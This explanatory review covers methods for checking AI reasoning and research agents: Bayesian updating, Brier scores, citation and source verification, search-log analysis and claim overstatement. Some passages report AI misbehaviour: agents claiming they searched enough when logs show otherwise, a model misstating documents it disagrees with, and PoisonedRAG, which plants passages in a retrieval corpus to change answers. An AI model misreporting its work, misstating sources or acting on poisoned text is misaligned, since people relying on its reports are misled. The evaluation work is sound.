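# Checking how AI systems reason: facts, coherence and changes of belief

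## The three questions asked of a model's reasoning

Researchers test an AI system's reasoning with process checks, which examine how the system reached its answer, and outcome checks, which compare the answer with what turned out to be true. Most of these systems are language models, programs that generate text and that people now use to search literature, weigh evidence and estimate the chances of future events. The methods for checking them come from logic, probability theory and the study of forecasting, and they address different questions, as one example can show.

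Suppose someone asks a language model assistant how likely the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is to approve a certain drug. The assistant finds reports of two late-stage trials, both favourable but neither decisive, and uses them to estimate a 70% chance. The user then mentions that a third trial has failed, and the assistant revises its estimate.

Did the assistant have the right facts? The two reports may not contain the results it attributed to them, and the third trial may already have been public when it searched. The assistant also needs to know the current rules. Older documents describe the FDA as expecting two successful trials, but in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), both senior FDA officials, announced that the default is now one adequate and well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence. Practice had already changed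 by then. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. An assistant that relied on the old rule would start from a false premise, even if it argued carefully from there.

A model's conclusion may not follow from its facts, even when the facts are correct. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform where AI systems predict clinical trial results before they are published, gives an example. Asked to predict the result of a trial named MIRACLE, the small open model Qwen2.5-14B sensibly retrieved a comparable earlier trial, MARVEL. But MIRACLE enrolled the subgroup of patients that MARVEL had excluded, and the model didn't account for the difference.

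The last question is whether the model changes its belief by the right amount. An assistant that lowers its confidence from 70% to 69% on news of a failed trial has barely responded, and one that drops to 2% has probably overreacted. Either could happen even if its facts and argument were sound up to that point.

Now let the FDA approve the drug. Approval is compatible with a misquoted report, with an argument that ignored who the patients were, and with a revision in the wrong direction. Luck alone goes a long way on yes-or-no questions, where a coin is right half the time. Memory can also pass for reasoning. On questions about whether a trial would meet its goal, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 led two other models on trials whose results may have been in its training data, with 80% balanced accuracy, and came last, with 58%, on trials whose results could not have been. (The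 other models' scores fell as well, so memory explains at most the change in rank.)

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the four combinations of valid or invalid reasoning with a right or wrong answer. Invalid reasoning with a right answer is a problem because it passes a check of the answer alone. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) attributes such cases to training, because developers typically reward reasoning models for correct final answers and do not directly supervise the reasoning. Researchers can also produce this combination on purpose. In one test from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model must answer a question correctly while giving a wrong explanation, and an evaluating model must then spot the flaw.

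### How a model answers, searches and reasons in writing

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each computation has a fixed depth, so when a problem needs more sequential steps than one computation allows, the model has to write down partial results and continue from them, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026). The text it writes on the way to an answer is its reasoning trace. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models that work this way have become mainstream, and they often generate and compare several answers in the trace before settling on one. Whether the trace reflects what actually caused the answer is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness.

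A research agent is a language model that also searches, reads documents and writes a report with citations. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes its work as a loop. The agent keeps a store of its plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. At each step it uses the store to choose whether to plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise, then updates the store with the result. After the last step it writes the report from the store. In the drug question, a poorly worded query at the start can keep the third trial out of the store, and so out of the later steps and the report.

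Reading traces and logs by hand is slow, so researchers often have another language model, called an LLM judge, grade the output. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes giving a capable model judging instructions along with the output to assess. In the drug case, researchers might give the judge one sentence from the assistant's answer and one trial report, and ask whether the report supports the sentence.

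### What "belief" means, and how far it should move

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence; someone with credence 0.25 in rain treats rain as a one-in-four chance. Whether language models have credences is contested. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests avoiding the dispute by speaking of a system's models, goals and probabilities, terms that people already apply to machines without supposing that the machines have minds. "Belief" is used here in the same limited sense, to mean the probability that a model states for a proposition, or that a researcher can extract from it, for instance by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that even if models have credences, the usual experiments may fail to measure them.

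Bayes' rule states how a belief should respond to evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 70% becomes 7 to 3:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the belief before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the belief after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

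The assistant could base its prior on how often such drugs succeed. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives figures for 2014 to 2023: 55% of drug programmes got through Phase III, the last stage of trials before a company applies for approval, and 92% of drugs reached the market once a company had applied. Multiplying the two gives about 51%, or roughly even odds, assuming companies apply after every Phase III success. To move from even odds to 7 to 3, the two favourable reports must be about 2.3 times as probable for a drug that the FDA will approve as for one that it will not. That ratio is reasonable if the results were indecisive, but far too low if both were clear successes, since 92% of drugs reached the market once a company had applied.

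Suppose the trial then fails, as happens for 20% of drugs that go on to approval and 60% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is one third, so the odds fall from 7:3 to 7:9 and the belief should drop from 70% to about 44%. If the failure were ten times as probable for a drug heading for rejection, the belief should drop to 19%. A checker can also work backwards from an assistant's new belief to find how much more probable it took the failure to be for a drug heading for rejection, and then judge whether that figure is believable. An assistant that moves only to 65% has treated the failure as 1.3 times as probable, and one that drops to 5% has treated it as 44 times as probable.

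Factual accuracy matters here too. An agency that will approve a drug on one sound study can more easily overlook a failure elsewhere, so an assistant whose notes contain the outdated two-trial rule may well overreact to the bad news.

One can multiply the likelihood ratios from several trials only if their results are independent of each other once the truth about the drug is fixed. Prasad and Makary's numbers depend on this. An inert substance passes one trial by chance 250 times in 10,000, and squaring that probability gives about 6 in 10,000 for passing two. If both trials compare the drug with the same outdated treatment, the second success adds much less evidence than the multiplication implies. Prasad and Makary make a similar point when they warn that badly designed trials can mislead no matter how many there are.

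Current models can do the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces ProteinWorld, an artificial task that gives the model the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret each observation. On the simpler version, recent open models came close to the exact Bayesian answer when they reasoned in writing first, but were far from it when they answered immediately. For a real drug, someone has to estimate the 20% and the 60%, and most of the room for dispute is in those estimates.

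### Scoring beliefs against results

Once the FDA has decided, one can score the assistant's probability with the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

If the assistant says 70% and the FDA approves the drug, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the FDA rejects it, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

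Under this rule, exaggerating a probability worsens a forecaster's expected score. If approval has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while one who says 90% has a worse expected score of 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends proper scores for training and testing forecasting systems.

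Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

Suppose the assistant gives each of 100 drugs a 70% chance of FDA approval. The assistant is well calibrated at that level if the FDA approves about 70 of them, and overconfident if the FDA approves only 50.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. An assistant that answered 51% for every drug entering Phase III would be close to calibrated but no help in telling a good drug from a bad one. Both measures also need many cases, because a single outcome can favor the worse forecast. Suppose an assistant is right to lower its forecast from 70% to 44% after the failed trial, but the FDA approves the drug anyway. The revised forecast scores 0.31, which is worse than the 0.09 for an assistant that ignored the trial and stayed at 70%.

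### What a check can examine

The text, meaning the answer and any trace, is the easiest part to examine. A reader can compare its claims with the trial reports and check whether each step follows from the ones before. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A reader can't tell from the text alone what the assistant came across and left out.

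That requires the log of the agent's actions, which lists the queries it sent, the pages it opened and the results it received. The log would show whether the third trial appeared among the search results and the agent passed over it. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, compares the log with the report to test whether the report includes the main findings of the research and whether the research supports the report's main conclusions.

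A checker can also ask the same model related questions and compare the answers. If the assistant gives 70% for approval in one conversation and 45% for refusal in another, the two add up to more than 100%, and a checker can spot the error without knowing anything about drugs. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tests how firmly a model holds a fact by asking about neighbouring facts. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) asks for a probability before and after adding one sentence that people have labelled as strengthening or weakening the hypothesis. Such experiments are much easier with a model than with a human analyst, who cannot forget a report on request. As Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) points out, researchers can control what an AI has seen and so run repeatable experiments on different ways of reasoning. For example, they could run the assistant a hundred times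 with the failed trial and a hundred times without it.

The last thing researchers can examine is the internal computation, the numerical activity inside the network as it produces the answer. Chalmers hopes eventually for "thought logging", a running record of what a system represents as true, probable or desirable. But before researchers can identify a belief from internal activity, they need an account of what would make a pattern of activity a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions for this but leaves open whether any model meets them. Many developers also keep the internals of their best models private, so outsiders often cannot examine them.

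### The judgement inside the check

Most of these checks depend on a judgement about whether a report supports a sentence, whether a step is valid, or whether an earlier trial is relevant to a new one, and whoever makes it can go wrong in the same way as the model. In the MIRACLE case, Wang and colleagues found the error with the help of a biomedical expert, who could see that the excluded subgroup mattered. An LLM judge that missed this, as Qwen2.5-14B had, would have passed the prediction. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* observes that judging an argument is usually harder than judging an answer. Many evaluations nonetheless treat the verdicts of LLM judges as the truth, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises because the judges make systematic errors.

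Some checks run without a judge. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses lists of relevant documents that people drew up for each question, so a program can check whether an agent failed to find the evidence or found it and failed to use it. People still had to judge relevance, but they did so when making the lists, which others can inspect.

Researchers disagree about what a check should rest on instead. Some compare each claim with its source document. Others prefer logged actions, since logs record what an agent searched for and opened. Those who favor logic want every step to be valid, ideally by the standard of a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. A consistency test requires only that a model's beliefs agree with one another. Rules of updating, such as Bayes' rule, limit how beliefs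 may change even while the truth is unknown. Forecasters tend to rely on results. They would score the 70% forecast once the FDA has ruled and give little weight to the reasoning behind it, but this method works only for questions that are eventually settled.

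## Checking claims against their sources

The main argument for checking claims against outside documents is that anyone can do it. If the assistant writes that a trial met its goal and links to the trial report, a reader can open the report and look. The reader doesn't need to understand how the model works, believe its account of its own reasoning or wait for the FDA's decision, and two readers who disagree can point to the same paragraph. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) add a practical reason in *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks for testing agents. Outsiders cannot see how commercial agents search and reason, so they can mainly assess the finished report, and complex research questions almost never have a standard answer to compare it with.

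Evaluations of citations often fail to separate four questions: whether the source exists, whether the model quoted it correctly, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. A program can usually answer the first two, but the last two require judgement about what the claim and the source mean.

### From a sentence to a score

Suppose the assistant writes, "It is a once-daily pill that cut relapses by 30% in both late-stage trials," and links to the report of the first trial.

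The checker, usually a language model, first splits the sentence into claims that can be right or wrong separately. Here the claims are that the drug is a once-daily pill, that it cut relapses by 30% in the first trial, and that it did the same in the second. The checker then adds the context each claim needs to make sense outside its paragraph. For example, it replaces "it" with the name of the drug, and if an earlier sentence mentioned a placebo, it describes the 30% as a reduction compared with placebo.

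Next, the checker fetches the linked page and looks for the relevant passages. If a sentence has no link, some checkers search for the best passage. Suppose the report describes a once-daily pill, states that relapses fell by 30% among patients who completed the treatment, and never mentions the second trial. An LLM judge should mark the once-daily claim as supported, the first-trial claim as partly supported because the assistant dropped the restriction to patients who finished, and the second-trial claim as unsupported.

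The checker then combines the verdicts. The score is 33% if only full support counts, 67% if partial support also counts, and 0% if the whole sentence gets a single yes-or-no verdict.

Evaluators therefore have to define partial support. Under the grading instructions in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a claim is fully supported only if every material part of it, including important qualifiers, appears in the sources. If the claim is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, a source that gives only the launch date partially supports it. Two sources that each cover one half fully support it together.

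Evaluators must also decide which sentences each citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, while *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it only to the nearest claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tells human annotators to consider the surrounding paragraphs and the reference list too. These rules can produce different scores for the same text. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of claims were supported by a different page cited elsewhere in the same answer, and that others were supported by search results the answer never cited. A strict rule counts all of these claims as failures, even though the model cited them incorrectly and did not make them up.

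Splitting a sentence into separate claims can change its meaning. For example, "If the third trial succeeds, approval is likely" must not become "approval is likely". A checker given "the company lowered the dose because two patients fell ill" may extract the lower dose and the illnesses, confirm both, and never test whether one led to the other. Checking claims one at a time also misses conclusions that are stronger than the cited evidence as a whole supports. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this overstatement "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*.

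Averaging over claims rewards padding. A report with three errors among ten claims scores 70%, and adding ten trivial true statements would raise that to 85% without fixing any errors. Du and colleagues discount one kind of padding by counting a fact only once if a report repeats it with the same link.

FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) established the splitting approach. It breaks a text into small factual claims and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. SAFE (2024) used a search engine to find the evidence, and VeriScore (2024) filtered out unverifiable statements. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) says that these methods measure whether a claim is true (factuality), not whether the cited evidence supports it (attribution). Evaluators could test attribution once agents began to attach links to their claims. DeepResearch Bench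 and its successors fetch the page an agent cited and judge the claim against it.

### Whether the source exists

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web addresses that ten commercial models and research agents had cited. A program requested each address and, if the page failed to load, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A saved copy meant that the page had once existed. Rao and colleagues counted a dead address with no saved copy as fabricated.

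By this rule, between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses were fabricated, and between 5% and 18% were dead, either because they were fabricated or because the page had disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of both. For OpenAI's research agent, 10% of addresses were dead, but the archive held copies of about two thirds of those pages, so most of the dead addresses had once worked. The archive is incomplete, so the method will sometimes count a real page as fabricated. The true fabrication rates could therefore be somewhat lower, although Rao and colleagues describe theirs as lower bounds.

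Most of those ten systems are now old. When GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a second set of questions, between 4% and 9% of their links were dead.

This failure is also the easiest to repair. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line link checker and let the same three models call it while they worked. Dead links fell below 1% for all three, and from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. However, the model has to act on the results, and the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the checker had flagged. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses because paywalls and blocks on automated visitors stopped it from opening them. When Rao and colleagues tried 600 of these in a full browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

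Fabrication is far more common when models cite from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. They looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes and reviewed near matches by hand, without using a language model as a judge. The indexes contained no matching paper for 55% of all responses and for 35% of responses from the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. Of the references it did give, 21% were fabricated. The passages may have been unusually hard, since 50 of the 69 had contained a fabricated reference when first published.

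A reference can be wrong even if the paper it names is in an index. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers with a working identifier in 78% and 77% of responses, respectively. Among those references, Opus listed the authors correctly 79% of the time and Sonnet 29%. A common error was to give the right first author and invent the rest, which a program that checks only titles would miss.

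*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) lists leading computer science conferences that have documented invented references, including NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ACM CCS 2026. It also criticises several commercial checkers for returning only "real" or "fake" without identifying which field of the reference is wrong. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on documents with invented references. They found the tools useful as early warnings, but the tools misread some references, relied on incomplete databases and gave inconsistent verdicts. A reference's absence from the databases is a reason to check further, but it may mean little for an obscure report or a very new paper.

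### Whether the quotation matches, and whether it is enough

A program can compare a quotation with its source character by character. Zhang and colleagues used this in a test of 14 models. They gave the models sections of four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked 222 questions, and required an exact quotation for every clinical claim. A program checked each quotation, allowing for formatting differences and for an ellipsis in the middle. An LLM judge, given only the question, the claim and the quotations, then decided whether the quotations covered every point of the claim.

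Claude Opus 5 gave a quotation for 98% of its claims, and all of the quotations matched the guidelines. The quotations fully supported only 37% of its claims, but 98% had at least partial support. The same answers can therefore look nearly perfect or mostly inadequate depending on whether partial support counts, and people rarely state that rule when they report a headline score.

Most of the other 63% of Opus 5's claims did have full support in the guideline sections that the model had read, but it had quoted too little of the evidence. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85%. A doctor with no time to open the guideline would still have had to take part of such a claim on trust. The smaller GPT-5 mini did best on the strict measure, with 78%.

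A matching quotation can also mislead. If a report states that "the drug was effective in patients under 65, but the trial found no benefit overall", and an assistant quotes only the first half, the quotation will pass a text comparison because every word matches. Only a judge who reads the rest of the sentence can notice the omission.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Published figures for support vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how researchers measure it.

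DeepResearch Bench is the usual reference point. An LLM judge extracts each statement with its link and removes duplicates, a program fetches the page, and the judge decides whether the page contains enough evidence for the statement. Rao and colleagues summarise the results as citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, but that range leaves out three lower-scoring search models from Perplexity. All 16 systems, which date from the first half of 2025, ranged from 39% to 94%, and the four dedicated research agents scored between 78% and 90%.

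An accuracy percentage also doesn't show how many citations are unsupported. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report with an accuracy of 81%, which implies roughly 25 unsupported ones. Rao and colleagues object that the benchmark assumes every cited page can be retrieved. They found that 18.5% of the links the Gemini agent cited were dead. If the 81% covers only pages that loaded, counting dead links as failures would lower it to about 66%, assuming that dead and live links were cited for similar numbers of statements.

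Onweller and colleagues tested 14 later models, from May 2026 and before, on 130 questions and scored working links, relevance and factual support separately. For 12 of the models, at least 94% of links worked. For all the frontier models, more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the specific facts only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. Finding that a cited page is relevant therefore tells a reader little about whether it contains the specific figure cited.

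Onweller and colleagues' method probably explains part of the gap, since it would be surprising if newer models had become so much worse at citing than the agents of 2025. They count a claim as failed if the source contradicts it, omits it or leaves the judge uncertain. They also treat each link as the source for all the text since the previous citation, though some of those sentences may not have been meant to rely on it.

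This problem affects their comparison across search budgets less, because the rule stayed the same throughout. When they raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. Longer searches may also lead a model to write sentences that draw on several pages, so that no single page supports the whole sentence.

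*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, takes a different approach. It uses 100 tasks based on real user requests, and 26 experts wrote the grading criteria, about 39 per task. Roughly half the criteria name facts that a good report must state, and others concern the citation of primary documents. Each criterion has a weight, negative for faults such as dangerous medical advice. An LLM judge marks each one as met or not, and the score, held between 0 and 100%, is

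score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of the positive criteria

The best system, Perplexity's own agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. A report loses the same points for leaving out a required fact as for getting it wrong, so the accuracy score does not mean that 32% of the agent's statements were false. Perplexity had an interest in the result, although the designers sent tasks back for revision whenever its agent scored above 90%.

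Scores on DRACO depend heavily on which model is the judge. The same agent scored 71% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 50% with GPT-5.2 and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three judges ranked the same four systems at the top in the same order, so the benchmark is better for comparing systems than for measuring how good each one is. Later models have scored much higher. A leaderboard from Steel.dev lists 86% for Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic ran that evaluation itself with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80% with the same judge and 59% with a version of Gemini. The leaderboard gives no separate figures for citations, so it does not show how much the 65% citation score has changed.

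A judge that makes mistakes distorts the scores even if it favours no system. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported ones. An agent whose citations support 95% of its claims would score 86%, and one whose citations support 40% would score 42%, so the gap between them shrinks. Ding and colleagues report that even judges trained for the task levelled off at an F1 score of about 80% on AttributionBench, a 2024 test of deciding whether sources support claims. F1 takes into account both missed cases and false alarms. Those judges used models that are now several generations old. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, which would reveal a large fault but not a small one.

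Current models seem able to find unsupported claims when they check them in isolation. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether anyone had already studied a given research question. For each cited paper, coders recorded how closely it addressed the question according to the answer, and GPT-6-Astra graded how closely it actually did, without seeing the answer. The models then checked their own claims separately. On one group of questions, the models other than Astra rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims. This is a good reason to run the check as a separate step, even with the same model. But Astra's grades decided which claims counted as wrong, so the result measures agreement among models.

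### Whether the claim is true

An assistant could write today that the FDA expects two successful trials, link to a real FDA document, quote it exactly and state only what the document supports. The claim would pass every check described so far, but it would be out of date.

A report can also get the facts right without giving readers a reliable way to confirm them. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) had three models write reports on the contents of a phone. In one case, all three recovered all 27 facts they were supposed to find, but only 168 of Gemini's 189 required citations and 145 of Qwen's were valid. Some of the invalid citations may have pointed to the right evidence under the wrong identifier.

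A model can also depart from a source because it takes the source to be wrong. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet accurately reported only 67% of documents that conflicted with what it held to be true, compared with 99% of those that agreed with it. When it reasoned in writing first, the 67% fell to 10%, and it often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. A support check should fail such an answer because it misstates what the document says, even though a reader may be better off with the correction if the document is mistaken.

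A check that starts from citations misses claims that have none. *DREAM* (2026) scores citation and factuality separately, and among three open-source research agents, Tongyi Deep Research came second for factuality with 55 but scored only 1 for citations, because it rarely tied a claim to a source. ReportBench, which Ding and colleagues describe, checks cited statements against their sources and uncited ones against the web. Neither check detects omissions, and Ding and colleagues point out that a report can keep a high factuality score by leaving out its hardest claims or wording them too vaguely to check. DRACO's lists of required facts penalise such omissions, but they need experts who know in advance what a good report should contain.

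A source may be unreliable, by accident or by design. Ding and colleagues cite an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which researchers planted a handful of passages in a collection that a model searched and changed its answers about 90% of the time. The model could then cite a real document that it had retrieved and that supported its claim, even if the claim was false. In an August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues concluded that no existing benchmark checked the whole chain from the claim to the citation, to the passage, to the reliability of the source.

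One response is to check the source's own claims on the open web. The judge in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* searches for a document's specific numbers, dates and named studies, and checks the institution that supposedly published it. It may call the document false only if neither web search nor its own training memory corroborates the central claim. This rule protects true documents on obscure subjects, but training memory is unreliable for anything that has changed. A judge that remembered the two-trial standard would accept the outdated FDA document. Agreement among websites can also mislead, because ten news stories based on one press release are not independent evidence.

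*CompareDR* (2026), published three months after the survey, has its judge give separate verdicts on whether the original citation supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. The judge must not use the extra sources to make up for a bad citation, or treat a page that failed to load as contradicting the claim. Under these rules, the assistant's sentence about the second trial would fail on citation but could still pass on truth if the checker found the missing report. This covers more of the chain, though a second source that agrees does not establish that the original one is reliable.

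Evaluators can also rate sources in advance. For each of its 214 questions, *Dr. Bench* (2025) includes links to sources that its experts consider trustworthy, so an evaluator can see whether an agent relied on them. Others can inspect and dispute such a list more easily than a new judgement made in each evaluation. But the list needs updating, and reliability depends on the claim as well as the source. A company's press release is good evidence for the date of a drug trial but weak evidence for the drug's safety, so a single rating will be wrong for some claims that cite it.

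## Checking what the model searched for, read and left out

Suppose the assistant reports on the two favourable trials, quotes both accurately and concludes that the evidence favours approval. Every citation supports its sentence, but the report will still mislead if a third trial failed and the assistant never opened its results, or opened them and left them out.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Search Shapes Conclusions* how an agent can reach a one-sided conclusion without misstating anything. An early favourable document leads it to send similar queries and open more favourable results, and it stops searching before it reaches the unfavourable ones.

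The agent's log can show whether the search engine never returned the failed trial, the agent passed over it, or the agent stopped searching too soon. The software that runs the agent's tools writes the log, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its work, which can be poor evidence. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in online stores that steer them towards worse products, and found that agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they went on to choose well. The logs were more informative, showing that in all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the hardest tasks, it had stopped on the first of 88 pages of products.

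A simple program can detect some failures from a log. In one run from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-max stopped working on a multi-stage research task after four turns, about 65 seconds in. It had proposed a hypothesis but written no code to test it.

### Grading the steps of a search

Most logs need interpretation, because a list of queries doesn't show whether they were good ones. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) introduces SeekBench, an attempt to grade each step. Three experts independently labelled 190 complete runs, with over 1,800 steps of reasoning, searching and answering. After each round they merged or dropped labels they could not apply consistently, which cut the set from 12 labels to 8. Their final agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is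 perfect. GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with the experts was 0.73, and Shao and colleagues then used it to label 28,493 runs.

Each set of search results gets one point for being clear and one for being sufficient, so good evidence scores 2. SeekBench then measures three things:

- Grounding is the share of reasoning steps in which search results support every factual premise.
- Recovery is how quickly an agent with poor results reaches good ones.
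- Calibration here means answering when the evidence is good and only then, which differs from the match between probabilities and frequencies.

The agents were all versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The base version answered without ever having reached good evidence in 63% of runs. Versions that developers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers did so in 35%. But the trained agents grounded a smaller share of their steps than the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which itself grounded only 27%. One trained agent, Search-R1, answered too early least often (23% of runs), but in 19% of runs it had good evidence and gave no answer. Agents recovered from poor results fastest when they refined a query or followed it up, while repeating the query barely helped.

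Several of these numbers depend on the labelling rules. A step that only states a plan counts as ungrounded because it contains no factual premise, which may explain much of the agents' low planning score. The sufficiency judge is given a query and its results but not the user's question, so results that answer only half of a two-part question can count as good evidence. An agent also gets credit for recovery if its final answer is correct, even if it remembered the answer and never found support for it.

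Telling agents when to stop has had limited success. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models often judged their search results useless but kept searching. Qwen3-8B stopped sooner when told it could give up, but it did so regardless of what it had found. The system in *Don't Stop Early* (2026) instead writes down what would count as sufficient evidence for each step before the search begins. A checker can also compare these criteria with the log.

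### Evidence that the agent found and did not use

A logged search may have had no influence on the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model tested, that information came from the model's own reasoning, not from a page it had retrieved, in more than half of the queries. The models were often trying to confirm a guess. When a search returned documents that supported the right answer, the models used them within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

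The same researchers removed all the supporting documents and let the models search what remained. MiniMax M2.5 answered 8% of the questions under these conditions, though it had answered 44.5% in at least one of four attempts without a search tool. A model can therefore have a long search history and still give a worse answer than it would have given from memory.

Newer models also leave evidence unused. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), agents investigate cyberattacks using system records and document the actions involved. For 20.0% of those actions, GPT-6 Astra never obtained the available evidence, and for another 22.4% it obtained sufficient evidence but didn't cite it in its report. Both failures lower the final score equally, but better searching would fix only the first.

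### Conclusions stronger than the sources allow

An agent can also find and cite the right documents but still claim too much. Singha Roy and colleagues built SmoothScore, released in October 2026, to measure this.

Suppose the assistant concludes that the drug prevents relapses. One model, the support agent, searches every document the report cites for passages that support the claim. Another, the skeptic agent, searches the same documents for passages that limit or contradict it. The system then groups the passages by aspect, such as the size of the effect or the kind of patient, so that it compares a favourable result in mild cases with an unfavourable one in severe cases only where the two are comparable. An LLM judge scores the claim from 1 (not overstated) through 3 (materially overstated) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). One claim that scored 5 was that a training method "fundamentally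 resolves" a problem that, according to the sources, it only reduces.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four datasets. At least 22% of claims scored 3 or more for every system on every dataset. Gemini Deep Research did worst, at 85% to 93%, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 with web search.

For two of the systems, they also counted how many of the cited pages the system had opened. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. It relied mostly on extracts in the search results, which had a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited.

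A program can produce the page count by matching the cited addresses against the log, so anyone who repeats the count should get the same number. The overstatement score depends on a model's judgment. When two people scored 73 claims, the model's scores exactly matched one person's on 56% of them, about as often as the two people matched each other. However, of the claims the model scored 3 or more, that person gave only 62% a score of 3 or more. The ranking of systems is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

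The count is an imperfect measure because an agent may ignore a page it opens, and an extract may contain all that a simple claim needs. To test whether reading more would help, Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced overstatement much less, so opening more pages would not be enough.

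### Tracing an error to the component that made it

Many research agents are made up of several agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, searchers collect and summarise pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. If the report attributes a 30% fall in relapses to a source that gives no such figure, any of these agents could have introduced the error.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces the error backwards through the log. An LLM judge compares the faulty sentence with the material the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator reproduced that material faithfully, with its citations, the method moves to the agent that supplied it and repeats the test. It continues until it finds a fault or reaches the original page. The log holds the pages as the agents saw them, so the checker doesn't have to fetch them again and risk a paywall or a changed version.

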